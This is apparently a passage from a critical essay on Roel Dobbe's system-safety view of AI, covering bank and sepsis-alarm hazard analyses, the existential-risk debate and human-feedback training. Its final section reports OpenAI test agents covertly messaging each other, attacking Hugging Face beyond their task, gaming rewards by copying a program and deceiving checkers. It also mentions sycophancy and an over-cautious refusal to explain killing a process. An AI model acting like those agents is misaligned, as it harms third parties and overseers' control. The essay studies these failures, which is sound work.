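| Downstream impact | Errors travel into other processes. | Bank A found it hard to keep track of where staff used its models' outputs. |
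| Accountability | Nobody can explain a decision or answer for it. | Bank B could not fully explain to customers why it had emailed them. |

The 24 vulnerabilities are more specific than the dimensions, and each can belong to several. Some come from decisions made before any code is written, such as using machine learning for an unsuitable problem, drawing the system's boundary too narrowly or reducing fairness to a formula. Others arise during development, such as past discrimination in the training data, a badly chosen threshold and add-on models that explain a black box inaccurately. Once the system is in use, decision-makers may judge the same output differently, and developers and users may each think the other is responsible. The organisation may also extend the model to a new purpose, which Dobbe and Wolters call function creep, or have no fallback when the model fails.

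Bank A's checks show most clearly why the boundary matters. A second data scientist reviewed every piece of code, an independent team validated each model, and staff monitored performance monthly. Yet the IT department could change the underlying data without comparable checks, and the data scientists had to keep asking what had changed. The bank saw false alarms mainly as a waste of its analysts' time, and nobody mentioned that each one meant investigating an innocent customer. Staff believed that privacy law kept them from using data on ethnicity, so they could not test whether the model treated ethnic groups differently.

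Dobbe and Wolters went on to identify seven challenges:

- setting the system's boundaries
- dealing with problems that emerge in use
- understanding how people and models interact
- recognising hazards in data
- building shared knowledge and language
- being transparent
- putting regulation into practice

To address these, they proposed ten guidelines, including forming a multidisciplinary team at the start and giving different stakeholders channels for feedback. They did not test the guidelines and finished fieldwork in early 2022, before generative AI came into wide use.

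Dobbe and Wolters say the interviews validate the eight dimensions, but the support is uneven. Performative behaviour hardly came up at the banks, and four of the five civil society representatives had never come across dynamic change in practice. Dobbe and Wolters acknowledged that performative behaviour might matter less in these two cases, but later listed it among the banks' blind spots. As in the study of officials, interviewees' silence on a dimension can be counted as confirming it. The research is also linked to Deeploy, a Utrecht company. It began as Wolters's master's thesis, *Guiding the specification of sociotechnical Machine Learning systems* (2022), which Dobbe supervised along with an external supervisor at Deeploy. Wolters also gave the company as an affiliation in the article.

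### A hazard analysis of a sepsis alarm

An organisation that wants to prevent accidents needs a procedure for finding hazards in its own system, in addition to interviews, which can reveal what people worry about. Leveson and her colleague John Thomas developed one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA to AI under the name PHASE. They tried PHASE on an insulin pump that learns each patient's dose, software that draws storyboards from text, and an alarm for sepsis in premature babies.

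A Dutch hospital was developing the alarm, a linear regression model meant to warn doctors of late-onset sepsis before they suspected it. This dangerous infection resembles other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only once it has advanced. Doctors therefore tend to give antibiotics on suspicion, despite the side effects.

The analysis starts with losses, the things of value that someone could lose. In this case, the main loss was the baby's life or health, but the list also included time, the doctor's reputation, the patient's privacy and the quality of care. The analysts then draw system boundaries around the parts that designers can influence. Rismani and colleagues drew three, around data collection, model development and clinical use, and listed hazards within each. In clinical use, the doctor might misunderstand the prediction, wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics,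 or diagnose it too late.

The second step is a diagram of who controls what. Rismani and colleagues needed two versions for the alarm. If doctors are free to ignore it, the alarm is only feedback, and the doctor is at the top of the diagram. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm becomes a control action, and the software moves above the doctor. The code is identical in both cases, so testing the model could not reveal this difference.

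In the third step, the analysts use the four kinds of error from Leveson's theory to identify how each control action could be unsafe. The doctor orders blood tests and prescribes treatment, and the software raises alarms. Rismani and colleagues found twelve unsafe control actions across these three relationships. For instance, the software might miss a sick baby, raise a false alarm, warn too late or issue too many alerts.

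The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. In one scenario, the software sounds so many false alarms that doctors ignore them or switch them off, and the next real case goes unnoticed. In another, a late alarm leaves the doctor with an outdated picture of the baby's condition. The scenarios also cover problems that begin during development. Some entries in a medical record exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis, so a model trained on them may look accurate on old records without giving any earlier warning.

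Analysts should then turn the scenarios into safety requirements, but the PHASE guideline omits that task. The hospital might, for example, cap the number of alarms per shift and have someone review every case the software missed. Without such requirements, the analysis carefully lists dangers but sets no constraints. Its findings about clinical use are also hypothetical, because the software ran in shadow mode, making predictions that doctors did not use, and the analysts relied mainly on a published article and conversations with two of the software's developers.

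Rismani and colleagues argue that an audit of the model alone would not reveal the danger of a doctor who trusts or misreads an imperfect alarm. That is right, but hospital staff know about alarm fatigue and might have listed it without a diagram. Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that the results depend on who does the analysis, and that a scheme of control and feedback represents collaboration between people poorly. Piloting the guideline with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and presenting it at workshops helped them make it clearer.

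They did compare STPA with another method once, in earlier work on image-generating models. The other method was Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, in which analysts consider how each component of a system might fail. They found STPA more structured and better at picking up hazards that come from how a company works. But they compared only the two analyses, not what happened afterwards. None of the three studies, of officials, banks or PHASE, measured whether any organisation had fewer accidents.

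A small trial of STPA would be feasible. Two teams could analyse the same system before launch, one using STPA and the other holding an ordinary risk meeting, and an outsider could check both teams' lists of hazards against the incidents of the following year. The case for STPA would be considerably stronger if its team foresaw more of the incidents without listing many more false leads.

### Incidents, maps and environmental audits

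Such a trial depends on organisations recording their incidents, and the interviews with officials suggest that many are reluctant to do so. One interviewee told Delfos and colleagues that a mistake had set off a heavy political reaction and was still discouraging openness four years later. Delfos and colleagues suggested that researchers might help agencies share their experience anonymously. Aviation already has voluntary schemes for sharing safety information. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past disasters, cites an official audit of these schemes alongside the Delft studies.

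Researchers have also applied STPA retrospectively to the childcare benefits scandal. This is a reasonable way to learn the method but an easy test of it, because the analysts already know which losses to look for. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, combined system safety with actor analysis, the study of who is involved and what they want. The combination suits welfare, where a safeguard may be missing through oversight or because someone benefits from its absence. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, likewise drew attention to the political conditions that shape a design.

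Dobbe thinks people should map a system before they debate its ethics. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) similarly discusses participatory mapping with the help of algorithm registers. Registers are a convenient starting point because they are public, but an entry may not show who acts on an algorithm's output or where a citizen can object, so participants have to supply much of the map themselves.

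Bogdana Rakova and Dobbe drew the widest boundary in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023). They proposed that algorithm auditors also consider environmental justice, which concerns who is harmed by environmental damage. An audit of a welfare model might then extend to the data centre that runs it and the people who share its water supply. However, the welfare office can control a smaller share of the system as the boundary widens.

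### Influence on policy

In the biography in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe claims influence on environmental assessment in the EU's AI Act and on the development of the Dutch algorithm watchdog. A conference biography, *Roel Dobbe*, makes the broader claim that he informed the Act itself. Neither biography identifies a provision, consultation or official through which this happened, so the claim rests on his own account. TU Delft's *R.I.J. (Roel) Dobbe PhD BSc* lists an outside position in public administration and social insurance from January 2023 to January 2025, which may have given him a route to policymakers, but it does not name the organisation.

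The watchdog falls short of what Dobbe and his colleagues recommend. Delfos and colleagues wrote that the Dutch parliament gave the role to the data protection authority without extending its mandate, which remained tied to privacy law. In control terms, the authority had a new goal without any new means of pursuing it. Several other auditors and supervisors also published reports on government algorithms, and it was unclear how they divided the work.

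## The case against the existential-risk framing, and the replies, 2023–2026

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. A month later, Dobbe called him a hypocrite in an interview with the Dutch trade magazine Computable. Dobbe said Hinton had kept silent when Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who had warned about large language models. He said Hinton was now telling CNN that such concerns were less existential than his own about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people.

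Dobbe answered that existential dangers were already here. He listed AI's effects on the environment and the energy transition, the marginalisation of minority languages, interference in elections, and the mental harm that underpaid workers suffer while labelling data. This changes the meaning of "existential risk", which normally refers to threats to humanity's future. Labelling work can ruin someone's health, but it does not threaten that future. Dobbe could reply that the normal definition ranks a minority's losses last before anyone has compared them. That is a fair complaint about the ranking, but using one word for both kinds of danger makes them harder to compare.

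### Attention, interests and proof

Dobbe made a fuller case that November in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. He attacked the meeting of governments and technology companies that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just hosted at Bletchley Park. Across the interview and this piece, he argued that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from documented harms, serves the companies that spread it, and rests on unproven assumptions.

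For the claim about attention, he cited Politico's reporting on policy fellows in the British and American governments who promoted concern about existential risk. The fellows were funded by billionaires, most of whom, he wrote, subscribed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He added that groups already harmed by AI were missing from Sunak's guest list. This is evidence about who had access to ministers, but it does not show that governments did less about present harms as a result. Showing that would require comparing budgets, laws or opinion, which Dobbe did not do in either piece. His later policy brief contains a small piece of evidence against his claim. The first International AI Safety Report, a review for governments written by 96 experts and published in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, jobs, copyright and the environment alongside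 loss of control over AI.

Dobbe told Computable that researchers raise money by saying that today's AI is dangerous and that only they can build a safer kind. He said companies call their products superintelligent so that officials will think adoption is inevitable and leave the rules to industry. Some companies may well do this, but their motive for making a claim does not determine whether it is true. Hinton, his main target, had also just given up his position at such a company. Dobbe's accusation that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private is stronger, because others can check what the company did.

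His third argument was that superintelligence scenarios are ones "for which only science fiction books provide any proof of existence". The philosopher Huw Price had answered this kind of objection a month earlier in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to an editorial in *Nature*. He argued that the greater the potential damage, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise happens with probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking if *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C/L*, so if the loss is a thousand times larger, a probability a thousand times smaller is enough.

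Price used commercial aviation as a benchmark for how much risk to accept from AI that could threaten humanity. With some 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, and he offered that figure as a crude upper limit. By that standard, anyone who dismisses the danger has to be extremely sure of being right. Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he too had a stake in the question.

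The benchmark is weaker than the principle, because airlines have decades of records and Price does not explain whether his limit applies to each AI system, each year or the whole enterprise. The inequality also assumes that the precaution works. If it has one chance in a thousand of helping, the expected benefit falls a thousandfold, and the money might have prevented a smaller but certain harm. Price accepted that resources are limited and recommended that the same community work on both near and distant risks. His principle is a good reason to investigate a possible catastrophe, but it does not justify any particular policy discussed at Bletchley.

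System safety, Dobbe's discipline, gives him little reason to reject the existential-risk framing. It already defines hazards by assuming the worst surrounding conditions, and stakeholders can list human extinction among the losses they consider unacceptable. An analyst could then identify states that might lead to extinction, such as AI agents holding access that nobody granted them, and look for constraints that rule those states out. Dobbe could have made a stronger objection, that in 2023 nobody could diagram the operators, controls and feedback of a superintelligence. That objection weakens as real systems begin to show parts of the feared behaviour.

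### The definitions in the International AI Safety Report

Dobbe's engineering argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Dobbe set it out most fully in February 2025, a week after the International AI Safety Report appeared. The report defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as a user interface or content filters. It defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, such as dangerous information, nefarious use or costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings.

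The first definition leaves out the user. A hospital that trains its staff to use a chatbot, or forbids them to use it for prescriptions, makes patients safer without changing anything the definition covers. Dobbe thought the second definition more promising because it includes misuse and high-stakes settings, which both lie outside the model. He also noticed that the report recommended system safety by name in its body but left it out of the executive summary.

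He illustrated the difference between reliability and safety with two new examples. Face recognition can work perfectly for officials who use it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

Dobbe also objected to how the authors described unintended harm. They wrote that a malfunction can cause serious harm even when users intend none. Dobbe replied that developers can foresee the harm once they know about a malfunction, but lay users usually cannot. He warned of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person who had little control over the machine gets the blame.

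The report was meant to review technical methods, so it is not surprising that it mostly discussed them. It also conceded that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe accepted that finding but disagreed about what to do, since he saw no point in waiting for better methods if the model was the wrong place to look for safety.

### Training on human feedback

He was thinking mainly of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. AI companies commonly ask for answers that are helpful, harmless and honest.

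Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, examined the three goals named in the title. Dobbe, one of the seven authors, wrote the sections on the curse of flexibility and on what should replace the current approach. The paper's first objection is that nobody had properly defined the goals. In one influential study, paid raters could interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Choosing the less harmful of two answers also does not show that either is harmless. Raters also judge a text in isolation, although its harm depends on who acts on it and where.

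The goals can also conflict. A model that puts harmlessness first may refuse to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, which only means stopping a program. Putting helpfulness first may make a model sycophantic. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training for high ratings encourages agreement at the expense of truth. Agreeing with the user is harmless in some settings, but the authors cite reports of chatbots that encouraged people to harm themselves. They acknowledge it is hard to say how much the training contributed in any one case.

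These are good reasons to doubt a company that says human feedback has made its model safe. Dobbe goes further and argues that such training improves reliability but cannot by itself support a claim of safety. This is correct, but it understates how much can depend on the model. When someone in distress talks to a chatbot alone, there may be no nurse, supervisor or procedure between that person and the answer. The model's tendency to refuse or to urge the person to get help is then the main safety constraint in the system, even if it is unreliable.

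The authors suggested improving the method by showing raters the simulated consequences of an exchange before they judge it. They also went much further, urging the field to stop building or relying on very large general-purpose models and to prefer smaller ones with limited purposes.

### "Unsafe by design", certification and the AI Act

In his best-known formulation, Dobbe calls a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and says such models are "unsafe-by-design". This is hard to reconcile with his remark that neither a knife nor an AI model can be safe. If safety is a property only of whole systems, a model on its own cannot be unsafe either. He may only mean that the curse of flexibility makes such models too complex for anyone to check. That would be a serious practical difficulty rather than a contradiction in terms, and evidence could show it to be larger or smaller than he thinks.

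By 2025 he had partly moved to this milder position. When he asked himself whether general-purpose AI is fundamentally unsafe, he answered "In some ways, yes", and he advised people in many safety-critical fields to choose simpler models. This position is much easier to defend, because a hospital ward that needs a sepsis alarm doesn't need a general-purpose model.

He also opposed certifying or licensing frontier models, because he expected this to protect the companies' secrecy and market power without addressing risks that appear only in use. He compared OpenAI with the Peanut Corporation of America, whose chief executive had staff retest peanuts contaminated with salmonella until they got a negative result, and nine people died. This is an odd argument against certification, since the obvious lesson is that a company should not control its own tests. Five months earlier, Dobbe had told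 Computable that hospitals and grid operators should be able to build their own tools and have them certified against meaningful standards. The two statements are consistent if he wants inspectors to approve tools for known uses rather than models for every use.

He had a related complaint that the European Union's AI Act bases its legal requirements on product-safety standards, which are mostly technical. He cited a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry dominated the bodies writing these standards. He also criticised the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, then under negotiation, for assigning technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups. Product safety mainly concerns what a company puts on the market, a further limit that he did not mention.

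### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, told each agent to use one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to investigators from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates the most capable models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

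The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the answers. But they believed the grader would also check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Dobbe wrote in 2023 that the risks of complex models have nothing to do with "capabilities" or "intelligence". The break-in counts heavily against that claim. The agents found unknown flaws in other people's software, kept working for days and divided the work. Some accepted failing their own task to gather information for the rest, and METR concluded that the group reached milestones no single agent could have reached. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The human-feedback paper's claim that language models cannot reason also looks much weaker now. METR relied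 heavily on AI to read the transcripts and warned of errors, but OpenAI's account agrees on the main events.

Much of the evidence for Dobbe's side comes from that same account. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) disclosed that the company had run the tests with reduced safeguards. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the package store. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

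In Leveson's terms, OpenAI had feedback, but it did not reach the people who could act on it. Their process model was also wrong, because they thought they were repairing a server when they needed to control a large group of cooperating agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

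The test was also part of the hazard. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for cheating. One agent that had to recreate a program broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. The reward depended on the output and not on how the agent had produced it. Dobbe and his co-authors described the same weakness in training on human feedback, though this agent's training was of a different kind.

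Joshua Kroll of the US Naval Postgraduate School and three colleagues published *Unsafe at any AUC* in the same month. They share Dobbe's view of existential risk and reject questions about risk "from AI" as such, especially when these distract from how real systems fail. They argue that disasters usually look like freak accidents only to outsiders, because people inside the organisation knew of the danger and it failed to act. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. OpenAI's missed warnings fit that pattern well. But Price also cites Challenger, as a reason to listen when experts warn of a disaster that has not happened yet, and the case supports his argument just as strongly.

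Some commentators took the organisational reading too far. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told AP News, "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards", Governance Intelligence reported. That is true, but Cools also said that the system had followed the instructions in its prompt. METR found the opposite. The instructions restricted each agent to one flaw, and the agents went to great lengths to get around this limit.

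Dobbe's preference for limited-purpose models probably would not have helped either, because a model built only for hacking could still attack the wrong target. The incident gives more support to his doubts about product safety. The model that carried out most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Europe's reporting rules may not cover it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A certificate issued at the point of sale would have come too late. But a licence to train or test such models could have required proper containment beforehand, so the incident also weakens his case against licensing.

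Nobody died, and Hugging Face locked the agents out. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR did not examine whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about extinction, though it is strong evidence that agents can leave the limits set for them and deceive the systems that check them without any person directing it. In 2023 Dobbe could still treat that as fiction. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said other developers' models would soon be as capable. Dobbe's suspicion of such language has some basis here, because OpenAI's statement spreads the problem across the industry. But the admission did not obviously serve the company, which had already received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general.

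The two camps now recommend some of the same things. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers look for the root causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Dobbe had asked for audits, investigations and reporting systems in 2022. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* grouped the company's remedies under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Outsiders investigated the agents, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of the company's response, which OpenAI investigated itself.
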